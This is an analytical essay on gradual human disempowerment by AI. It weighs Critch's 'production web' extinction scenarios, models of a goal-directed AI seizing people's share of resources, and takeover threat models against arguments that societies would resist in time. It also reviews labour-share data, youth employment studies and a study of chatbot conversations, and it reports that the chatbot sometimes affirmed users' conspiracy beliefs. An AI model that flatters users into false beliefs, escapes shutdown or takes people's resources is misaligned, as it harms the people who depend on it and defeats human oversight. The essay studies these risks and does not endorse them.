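|---|---|---|
| Output lost | 30 | 2.5 |
| Tax revenue lost | 9 | 0.75 |
| Share of the government's 30 units of revenue | 30% | 2.5% |

A government that loses 30% of its revenue has to do something about the epidemic, the strike or the schools, while one that loses 2.5% can wait, even though people are just as ill or angry. This simplified example assumes that machines carry on as usual while the workers do badly.

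The workers in the second country need not be poorer. If AI raised total output to 1,200 units and workers still earned 60, they would be as well off as before but have only 5% of the total. Halving their output would again cost the government 2.5% of its revenue, so it would have much less to lose by neglecting them.

In what political scientists call rentier states, many of which sell oil, the government gets most of its money from sources other than its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, follows Kulveit and colleagues in arguing that governments that rely on AI taxes would be in a similar position. They would have little financial reason to provide good schools and hospitals, or to give citizens a say in how the government spends its money.

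*Position* gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Poverty has been extremely high in Venezuela in recent years, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose government has used oil money to pay for public jobs and cheap fuel. Saudis are richer than most of the world's people but cannot vote their king out. Rentier states are therefore better evidence that people could lose political power than that they would become poor.

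Norway also earns a lot from oil but is still a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which probably helped. This supports the advice in *Position* to pass a tax on AI early, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens.

### Why the losses could reinforce each other

People often use one institution to correct another. They elect a government to regulate companies, or rely on newspapers to expose a corrupt government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these institutions at the same time. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising to help them automate more. A government that depended on those companies for revenue would be reluctant to restrain them. People who got most of their news and companionship from AI might not object.

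Citizens can lose control without their government gaining any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that a government can strengthen its own control by restricting free speech, but adds that several groups can lose control at the same time. Systems that rely on people are less likely to fail all at once, because different people make different mistakes. If judges, journalists and officials all relied on the same few AI models, one fault could mislead them all.

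Gradual loss of control develops differently from most climate damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies it as non-linear because it comes from many systems affecting one another. The paper classifies the environmental harm from AI's energy use as linear, meaning that it follows a fairly direct path from cause to effect. The climate also has feedbacks, but scientists can measure them and have found physical limits to most of them. Nobody has found a comparable limit to the feedback between money, politics and culture.

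### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence but may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get what they need to live.

Under Greaves's definition, humanity's loss of influence to AI systems would be existential only if it were permanent and the resulting future were worth far less. Relative disempowerment alone may not be a catastrophe. European aristocrats lost most of their power during the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. Many of their descendants have better medicine and more comfortable homes than the aristocrats did. This example may not carry over to AI, however, because the aristocrats' power passed to other people, whose interests mattered just as much.

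Relative disempowerment could also turn into absolute disempowerment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI with its own goals that trades with people. The AI's gains from trade fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Even if the economy were so large by then that people needed only a tiny share of it, the model implies that this share would be safe only while the AI's dependence on people and the cost of a conflict with them together exceed the share.

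Suppose people need 1% of all resources. If an AI would lose 0.8% by giving up their help and another 0.5% in a conflict, it does better by leaving them alone. If progress in robotics cuts the value of their help to 0.1%, the total loss falls to 0.6%, and taking their share becomes worthwhile.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the AI's goals. People lose nothing in the model if the AI can achieve all its goals without using their land, energy or materials. Laws could also protect people if those laws still bound the AI after people lost their leverage.

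### From a machine economy to extinction

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has described how absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines that companies start using software to help managers and soon let it do the managers' jobs. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then begin to trade with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web". Eventually they can make everything they need without human workers or customers.

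At first, people get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to show a court that anyone has been harmed. Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much. By the time people are sure that the companies are not acting in human interests, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

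Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping the people who use it.
2. Competition pushes organisations to hand control to AI, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with each other.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow down, or by how much.
4. The automated companies no longer need people as workers or customers. They have no commercial reason to protect them and eventually do them harm.

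They support these steps mostly by analogy. People built the fossil fuel industry, yet governments find it very hard to regulate, partly because oil companies interfere. Colonies that once depended on a home country have grown strong enough to revolt against it. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible.

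Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others have to follow or fall behind. All three end in extinction, because competition to produce more eliminates whatever is slower, including people. Making one company or AI system behave better would hardly change the outcome, which makes the harm diffuse.

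In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch calls this process "industrial dehumanization" and gives it about a 50% chance of causing extinction. He divides industry into a machine economy, which includes mining, construction and freight, and a human economy, which includes farming, health care and education. Machines need only the first, so the human economy could decline as automated industry grows. Critch wants to protect it by building profitable businesses that serve people and would lobby for policies that keep people alive and well.

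*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes what that withering could mean for farming. In one scenario, landowners find that solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn more than crops. Food becomes scarce, and people cannot outbid machines. In some places, pollution reaches levels that poison people but do not affect machines. Most people starve, although nobody intended to kill them.

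Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction. The early steps are easier to believe than the last one. Companies already automate to keep up with competitors, and governments already compete to attract them. But destroying the farmland and the air would take a long time and be obvious to everyone, so people would die out only if they were unable to stop it even then.

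### Which limiting conditions fail

The perfect storm weakened some of the six conditions that keep climate change from becoming existential. Gradual disempowerment does more damage to them:

| Limiting condition | Does it hold in gradual disempowerment? |
|---|---|
| The hazard has a physical ceiling | Not a useful one. Shortages of energy or chips could slow automation, but people could lose all their influence long before resources ran out. |
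| Harm is uneven | Only if countries that kept people in charge could compete with those that did not and defend themselves against them. |
| Damage weakens its cause | Only at first. Unemployed people buy less, but automated companies could eventually sell to each other. |
| People can reduce the harm and adapt | Less and less, because this ability is what they are losing. |
| Firms and states need people | No. The loss of this need is where the argument starts. |
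| Survivors could rebuild | Not in the same way. People would have to take back control from institutions that were still working. |

Geography protects some regions from the worst of climate change, but a country that limited automation would have no such protection. It might become poorer and weaker than its rivals, which could then buy up its companies or threaten its borders. It could still survive as an exception, especially if it had nuclear weapons or its rivals had no use for its land.

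The condition about rebuilding changes most. Survivors of a collapse would face hunger and ruined cities, but nothing would be working against them. After the Black Death, labour was so scarce in much of western Europe that wages rose and the surviving workers gained bargaining power. A disaster would not give bargaining power to people whose work nobody needed.

The low existential risk from climate change is therefore very weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, in which people may have plenty of habitable land and still lose control of it. But the argument from Kulveit and colleagues also has weak steps.

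### If AI serves people faithfully

People can lose their jobs to machines without losing power. Retired people in rich democracies produce little that anyone sells, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. People also trust pilots and surgeons whose work they could not do or check, and neither group has seized political power. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, humanity might similarly keep its power while AI did the work.

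The comparison is partly fair, but retired people live among workers who are often their children and who expect to retire themselves. No country has ever had a whole population whose work nobody needed.

AI could also help people use their power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests accurately while keeping up with automated competitors. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how such delegates could take part in lawmaking for people who lack the time or expertise. Even a system that only told people when a proposed law affected them could help, since representatives now have to guess what voters want between elections. But the paper questions whether people should let AI replace them completely in decision-making, however faithful it is.

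Some critics think gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners are still in control, and the worry is that a few people will have too much power. If the systems do something else, the problem is ordinary misalignment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the idea useful mainly for showing how competition could contribute to these two dangers.

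The critics are right that "faithful" has to mean faithful to somebody. If AI obeyed only a few people, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats this case as it treats an AI with its own goals, except that the outcome depends on how much the people in control care about everyone else. Critch thinks some people in control would not care enough. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that 1% to 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction for some other goal.

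But the critics overlook what can happen when many owners each have an obedient AI. Every employee of an oil company may do exactly what the company asks, and the planet still gets warmer. Similarly, each AI system could faithfully help its own company or country stay ahead, while competition between them produced an outcome that none of them wanted. Better alignment would help only if people could also use it to make and keep agreements.

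### If people own the AI

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, disputes the idea that people could let AI do the work and stay in charge by owning the machines, living on the profits and giving the orders. It compares humanity's position with that of the aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was the main form of wealth. Nobody was better placed to profit from industry, yet they lost most of their relative power within one or two centuries.

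Millidge thinks this happened partly because the new wealth took a different form. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and most of the gains went to new companies. Investors today might not avoid the aristocrats' mistake by buying index funds, which hold shares in many listed companies but mostly leave out start-ups, where much of the growth would be. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, also notes that very rich investors can buy into private AI companies that ordinary pension savers cannot.

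Even a small leak adds up. Suppose AI systems can own property, and in each round of investment 1% of the value goes to them instead of to the existing human owners. The human share after n rounds is

human share = 0.99ⁿ

If existing owners kept 99% in each round, their share would fall below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they usually keep less than half of the new value. If they kept exactly half in each round, their share would be under 1% after seven rounds. Even then, if the whole economy tripled in every round, their wealth would grow about seventeenfold over those seven rounds.

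This calculation holds only if AI systems can own property. The aristocrats lost their wealth to other people, not to machines. If the law allowed only people to own property, and courts enforced it, any wealth one owner lost would go to another person, and humanity would still own everything. Millidge largely accepts this, and wants to prevent independent populations of AI systems that can trade and support themselves. Millidge thinks there is little commercial reason to build such systems, because obedient ones would be more useful.

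The more serious problem is that owners often have little control over what they own. Shareholders rarely know what happens inside a company, and people who hold shares in thousands of companies can hardly follow any of them. Managers know far more and care more about the outcome. AI managers could be faster and cleverer than human ones, and would work in industries their shareholders did not understand. Millidge concludes that people could pass the point of no return while still owning most of the economy on paper.

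Ownership also protects only the owners. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that capital will keep its power, and warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste. It also argues that the powerful will have less incentive to care about other people, which would make a slow catastrophe more likely. So even if Millidge is wrong and ownership keeps some people in control, most people would need another safeguard. Property rights also need a safeguard, since a government can change the law and take property away.

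### If people can still vote

Votes are the obvious candidate, because people do not have to be useful or rich to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new type of corporation for AI agents and considers the objection that these corporations could come to control much of the economy. It answers that people could still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the profits, either to those who had lost their jobs or to everyone as a basic income. Millidge also expects political power to last longer than economic power, and thinks governments may well share out a large part of the new wealth.

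Critch and Tsimerman imagine one way people could lose this safeguard. Robots become so good at conversation that many people think of them as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. Robots then run for office and win. Once robots outnumber human voters, people have little influence even if they all vote together. Governments could prevent this particular outcome by denying AI systems the vote, though that might be unjust if the systems were sentient.

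It would be harder to make sure that elected politicians could still do what voters asked. In one of Critch's versions of the production web, people can still vote, but voting no longer helps them. They beg their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find that they could do so only by starting a civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them.

A government that still controlled the police, the army and the power supply would be in a much stronger position. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives control of computing, such as chips and data centres, as a way for people to keep their leverage. A government that controlled the data centres could switch off an AI system, which could limit harm in a way that is not possible with the carbon dioxide already in the air. The protection would weaken if AI systems ran in many countries,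 or if hospitals and food supplies could not work without them.

### What would make the loss permanent

All these safeguards could fail for a while without causing an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a stricter test, which is whether people have permanently lost the means of revising the arrangement. To pass, people must have a realistic way to challenge what AI systems do, change the systems' goals and take authority back, but they do not have to supervise every decision or understand every machine. They could depend on AI, or temporarily lose control of it, and still pass.

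By this standard, a country that let AI run its tax office would be safe as long as the next government could replace the system. The production web would fail the test if its facilities were too well defended for anyone to close. It is harder to judge a case where shutting down the automated companies would cause ten years of hunger, because people could do it but might never agree to. Critch and Russell expect even a well-organised shutdown to bring decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

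Even a very long loss of control might not be permanent. Kings ruled most of Europe for many centuries before their subjects took power from them.

But gradual disempowerment could be harder to reverse than a collapse, because the institutions that had pushed people aside would still exist and might be growing stronger. It could also be harder to reverse than a monarchy, because kings needed their subjects' labour and taxes, which their subjects could withhold. People who were no longer needed would have to find another source of power.

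Collapse and gradual disempowerment also enter a calculation of risk separately. The formula P × (1 − Q) covers only existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a second term for those that do not:

total existential risk = P × (1 − Q) + R

R is the chance that people permanently lose control, or suffer some other existential outcome, without such a catastrophe. In the earlier example, P was 20% and Q was 99%, which gave a risk of 0.2%. If R is 2%, the total is 2.2%. If new evidence showed that societies recover from disasters even better than expected, and Q rose to 99.9%, the 0.2% would fall to 0.02%, but the total would still be 2.02%.

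Evidence that people can survive storms, famines and plagues is mostly evidence about Q. To argue that R is low, a sceptic has to show that people would keep some means of revision, or that they would act before they lost it.

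## Judge whether societies would respond in time

The sceptic's best reply to the argument about gradual disempowerment is that people would fight back. People who are losing their jobs or their say in government usually notice and object, and they would do so long before machines had made them powerless. If so, the process would stop partway, and the low existential risk from climate change would be a better guide to AI risk than it has seemed so far.

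This reply depends only on the prediction that resistance to AI would grow faster than people's ability to resist would decline. It could hold even if Adams's law, that people always avoid slow disasters, is false.

### Resistance as negative feedback

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made the most detailed case for this prediction in August 2026. He thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues were right to bring economics, politics and culture into the study of AI risk. But he complains that every feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe with hardly anyone opposing it. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

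Jedlička starts with how people interpret a technology, because they act on what they believe about it. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, AI could provoke resistance before it had done much harm. When a company lays people off, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the real cause.

Beliefs like these can lead to organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise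 than earlier victims of automation did.

Jedlička also draws on reactance, a psychological theory that people who feel they are losing a valued freedom become motivated to get it back. An AI system that watched people or kept telling them what to do might provoke this reaction. But other people might grow attached to the system, and many workers would depend on the AI industry for their livelihoods. He therefore expects conflict between "AI-loyalists" and opponents of AI, rather than a united public.

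If such a conflict changed the course of AI before the most advanced systems existed, he would call it a "social singularity". A prediction that people will lose control could then prove false because it alarmed them into acting. Schubert similarly argues that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster.

Jedlička's complaint about feedback is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues describe one negative feedback, the collapse of societies that failed their people, and worry that AI would remove it. They also consider revolt, though Jedlička says they treat it briefly and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. He is more convincing when he says they tell us too little about what people would do while they still had power.

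His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that they win. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, who failed to get rid of the looms. Factory workers did gain shorter hours and better pay over the following century, largely through unions and the vote. But unions had power because factories could not run without workers, and AI might take that power away.

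Jedlička concedes that a government that crushed an uprising might entrench the existing order for decades, or for good, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, because escaping earlier technological traps does not guarantee that societies will escape this one. He concludes that the future is less likely to be smooth than the gradual scenarios suggest, but he does not claim that people would keep control.

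### Different countries, different paths

Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence. Jedlička doubts that it would be global, because countries have very different institutions. The European Union (EU) has long regulated markets and protected workers. China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy. In the United States, the federal government has mostly relied on companies to manage risks voluntarily.

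These differences would greatly reduce the risk if each region's fate were independent of the others'. Suppose that people in each of three regions had a 30% chance of permanently losing control. The chance that all three did would be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If the other two always followed the first region to automate, the chance would be 30% again. The true chance is probably between those two figures, since a region can hold back for a while but may fall behind its rivals.

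China also shows why a strong response to AI does not always protect people's influence. Jedlička suggests that the Party's control could help it limit the damage from AI, and that the Party could also tighten its hold on what people read about AI. A government that did both would control AI, but its citizens would have no more say than before and perhaps less.

Early choices may matter a lot because they can be hard to reverse. Jedlička's example is the Gauge Act of 1846, in which the British parliament settled a dispute over the distance between the rails of a railway track. An early rule that reserved certain decisions for people could last in the same way, and so could an early decision to let AI make them.

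### How fast organisations change

Even if resistance is slow to form, people may have plenty of time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what AI can do. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

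Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were "normal" in that nobody had to treat them as a separate species. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor.

Companies' experience so far fits this view. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent business surveys in which organisations struggled to expand their use of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Management and oversight problems held them back more than technical limits did.

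Slow adoption helps because it gives people time to see what is happening, and because many of the things that slow AI down are also chances to refuse it. A regulator can reject an application, a professional body can require a human signature, and a manager can decide that the old way works better. Simons and colleagues make a similar point about teams. Differences in knowledge and personality cause friction, but the friction helps team members notice problems and change course. A group of AI agents might carry out a bad plan without changing course.

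However, gradual disempowerment is supposed to be slow. More time helps only if people use it, and slow change may never produce the shock that makes them act. The average pace may also be a poor guide to how quickly change can happen. A new company can build itself around AI from the first day and take customers from an old one that has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some obstacles. They regret the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and the bans on legal advice from AI, and they would like faster drug testing. They say that institutions are an important source of stability and need reform to keep serving their purpose. Each of these reforms could be a good idea, but a long series of them might remove most of the points at which a person has to agree. Whether the reforms would preserve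 human influence depends on who could still block a decision afterwards.

### Adapting to AI

Bernardi and colleagues ask what people could do once a risky AI system is in use. They define adaptation to AI as reducing the expected harm from a given system at a given level of use. They compare this to adapting to climate change, and compare controls on the AI systems themselves to cutting emissions.

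They expect such controls to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Governments can supervise a few large developers much more easily than thousands of small ones, so society will increasingly have to cope with whatever AI systems people choose to use.

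Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three stages, which they apply to fake videos in an election. A government can try to avoid the harmful use by making election interference a crime. It can defend voters by teaching them about fakes and labelling genuine footage. If the fakes still mislead people, it can remedy the damage by investigating openly and, in an extreme case, rerunning the election.

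This works well for harms that leave people in charge. But every measure in the example needs somebody to carry it out, such as a court, an electoral commission or an informed public. Bernardi and colleagues also include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among the risks that society could adapt to. To adapt to that loss, people would have to protect their ability to make decisions while relying on it to respond.

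A society could also remedy the wrong loss. Bernardi and colleagues mention that a government could pay people who lost their jobs to AI more than they used to earn. Those people would still have lost the ability to go on strike.

Societies might not pay for adaptation in time. Simons and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks. The report argues that each company or agency spends too little on making society more resilient because everyone shares the benefits. Climate policy faces the same problem.

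### Why the response might come too late

Two replies to the sceptic remain. The first, made by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, is that competition punishes whoever holds back. The second is that displacement weakens the people who would have to respond.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the second problem as a chain of events:

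1. AI systems start to allocate public money and attention much faster than people can.
2. Human discussion begins to look like an expensive delay, so institutions cut it.
3. People get less practice at making decisions and become worse at it.
4. Eventually they can no longer challenge what the systems decide, and the loss becomes irreversible.

The first three steps are plausible, but the last is a big jump. People who are out of practice can relearn a skill if someone still has it or they kept good records. Airlines make their pilots practise flying by hand even though autopilots do most of the flying, and governments could require similar practice of judges and officials. But governments would have to decide to do so while human skill still seemed worth maintaining.

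People might also fail to notice the loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons could shrink in steps too small to detect until people had already handed over their authority. It recommends research on detecting such trends early, and repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues to look for the still unknown thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger.

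Reactance does not protect people from a loss they do not feel. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) reviews three classic accounts of power. In 1957, Robert Dahl defined it as getting people to do what they otherwise would not do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep people from ever being offered certain options. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which leaves them with nothing to complain about. An AI that gave orders might cause a revolt, but one that slowly changed its users' wishes probably would not. The paper's mathematical model covers only the first two kinds of power, so it does not estimate how likely the third is.

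All these arguments are about timing. People respond in time if

recognition + agreement + enforcement < window

Societies respond in time if they can recognise the problem, agree on a policy and enforce it before they lose the power to do so. Suppose recognition takes four years, agreement three and enforcement two, for a total of nine. If they have ten years before they lose that power, they succeed with a year to spare. If AI displaces people twice as fast and they have only five years, the same response comes four years too late.

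Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to expect a long window, and Jedlička gives reasons to expect early recognition. But the two sides of the formula may be linked, because people who are losing influence may also take longer to agree on a response and enforce it. No one can put reliable numbers into the formula, but there is now some evidence about how far displacement and the response to it have gone.

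### Pay as a share of income

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that 2026 is likely to be the first year since 1929 in which the share is below half. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that labour's share of output, a separate official measure, was 53.0%, the lowest since that series began in 1947.

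Most of this fall happened before AI could have caused it, although it looks like what Kulveit and colleagues would predict. The share peaked at about 58% in 1970. Economists blame cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about six times as much as the retailer Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks that the productivity gains behind the latest decline also largely predate the AI boom.

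Some of the fall comes from how income is classified. Partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their pay as business profits, which the official figures exclude from labour income.

A low labor share of GDP also does not mean that people have lost control. In Taiwan, employees' pay fell to 41.27% of GDP in 2025, a record low, according to the news site 聯合新聞網's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*. Yet Taiwan is a lively democracy. An official there attributed the fall to the AI boom, which had enlarged the electronics industry, where companies spend much more on machines than on wages. Profits also reach households as dividends, so pay alone does not show who gains from growth.

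Pay made up 32.7% of the value produced in Taiwanese manufacturing and 47.3% in services. If the two sectors were the same size, pay's overall share would be 40%. If manufacturing then grew to 60% of the economy, that share would drop to about 38.5%, even if nothing changed for workers within either sector.

Workers' share of American output is still far above the level at which a government might stop needing them, which was 5% in the earlier tax example. The share has fallen by an average of 0.15 percentage points a year since 1970, and at that rate it would take about 300 years to reach 5%. This is not a forecast, because the decline has been faster recently and AI could speed it up a lot. But American firms and governments still depend heavily on workers.

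People who follow these figures disagree about whether politics would stop the fall. Jason Draho of the bank UBS told the Wall Street Journal that if the share keeps falling sharply, "politics start to push back", but Daco told Roytburg that 50% is not a floor. Discontent over living costs helped the Democrats win the 2026 midterms, which is a small example of the negative feedback that Jedlička describes. But the voters were angry about prices and pay, which a government can respond to without doing anything about AI.

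### Young people's jobs

If AI is displacing workers, the effect should be clearest among people just starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company, to compare jobs AI can do much of, such as software development, with jobs it can do little of. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the others, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

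A revised version from August 2026 puts the gap at 19%. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, or 19% below parity. So more than half of the gap comes from the decline, and the rest from growth in the less exposed jobs. The researchers found little or no difference for workers of all ages together.

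The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. *Stanford* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, reports that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was common. The payroll sample also shows larger differences than national surveys do. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against the technology sector or interest rates as the explanation.

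Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to look for an effect on unemployment. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

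Both findings could be correct. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a hospital, and so be absent from programming payrolls but still employed. Neither study measures whether young people are losing influence, and a person who changes occupation still earns wages, pays taxes and votes.

How these jobs disappear may matter more for the sceptic's argument than how many do. Employers are mostly hiring fewer beginners, while layoffs have stayed stable. Khurana (2026) says in an opinion column, *AI Needs to Help Young Workers*, that this causes a company little disruption, since its existing staff keep their jobs. Hiring fewer beginners also makes resistance harder to organise. The Luddites shared a trade, a town and workmates, whereas people whom nobody hired have no workplace to strike in and may never know that AI was the reason.

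### Dependence on chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They counted people as disempowered in a situation if they had false beliefs about it, made judgements that were not true to their own values, or acted against those values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest for their potential to cause each of these problems. On a four-level scale, its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

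Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot agreed with users who believed they were the victims of a conspiracy. Sharma and colleagues estimate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

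Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Some people asked the chatbot what to write to a romantic partner and sent its answer word for word.

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. The researchers found evidence that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

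Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers could not identify the cause. New models came out at about that time, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

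The ratings weaken the case for relying on reactance. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them. Users who showed signs of adopting false beliefs were also more satisfied than average. But users who had judged or acted against their own values were much less satisfied than average and often expressed regret. People seem to object when they notice that something has gone wrong, but not when the chatbot has persuaded them that nothing is wrong.

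Even so, the study falls well short of measuring gradual disempowerment. It looked at single conversations with one company's product and could not follow anyone over time. Its definition counts a prisoner as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values, even though he has very little control over his life. A whole society could count as empowered in this sense while AI ran its economy. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it affects people's beliefs, judgements or actions, so the study would miss some of the decline in ability that *Policy myopia* warns about.

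Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between the two. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster but express their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people care about even while humans still appear to be doing it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests rating people's influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). No existing statistic comes close to measuring this. Even a perfect measure would describe only the present, so a low score would not show whether people could still recover what they had lost. It also would not show which people had influence or which decisions they could still contest.

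### Laws and public opinion

Governments have begun to regulate AI. China issued binding rules for generative AI in 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act directly protects human agency by requiring human oversight of some high-risk systems, although an overseer who approves everything adds little protection. The American approach is less strict, and Jedlička thinks the three approaches are likely to remain very different.

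These laws show that governments can still impose rules on powerful companies. But the rules mostly concern safety, illegal uses and, in China, political content, so they do not show that governments would limit AI when it was profitable and popular. No major law limits how much of a country's work or decision-making AI may take over. Voluntary commitments are even weaker evidence, since a company can abandon them when a rival pulls ahead.

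Many people are worried about AI. Khurana cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 48% of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those over 50. Young people are not usually more sceptical of a new technology than their elders, and Khurana says that opposition is growing among young people of all parties.

But worry does not always lead to action, and the most worried generation has the least power. Members of Congress are on average ten years older than in 1981, and the average American chief executive is 61. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an opinion piece, argues that the left, which one would expect to defend workers, has mostly dismissed AI as a word-guessing machine instead of preparing for it, though it names Senator Bernie Sanders as an exception. If the piece is right, the mobilisation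 Jedlička expects could be slow to start even among people who dislike AI.

We also cannot learn from a survey what people would give up. Someone may expect AI to harm society and still use it every day because it helps them, just as many people who worry about the climate keep driving.

### Ozone, climate and AI

The best precedent for a quick response is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty came 13 years after scientists warned about these chemicals, but only two years after they reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Rich countries had almost stopped making the main chemicals by 1996.

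Climate policy has been much slower. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, yet global emissions had not clearly peaked by 2025.

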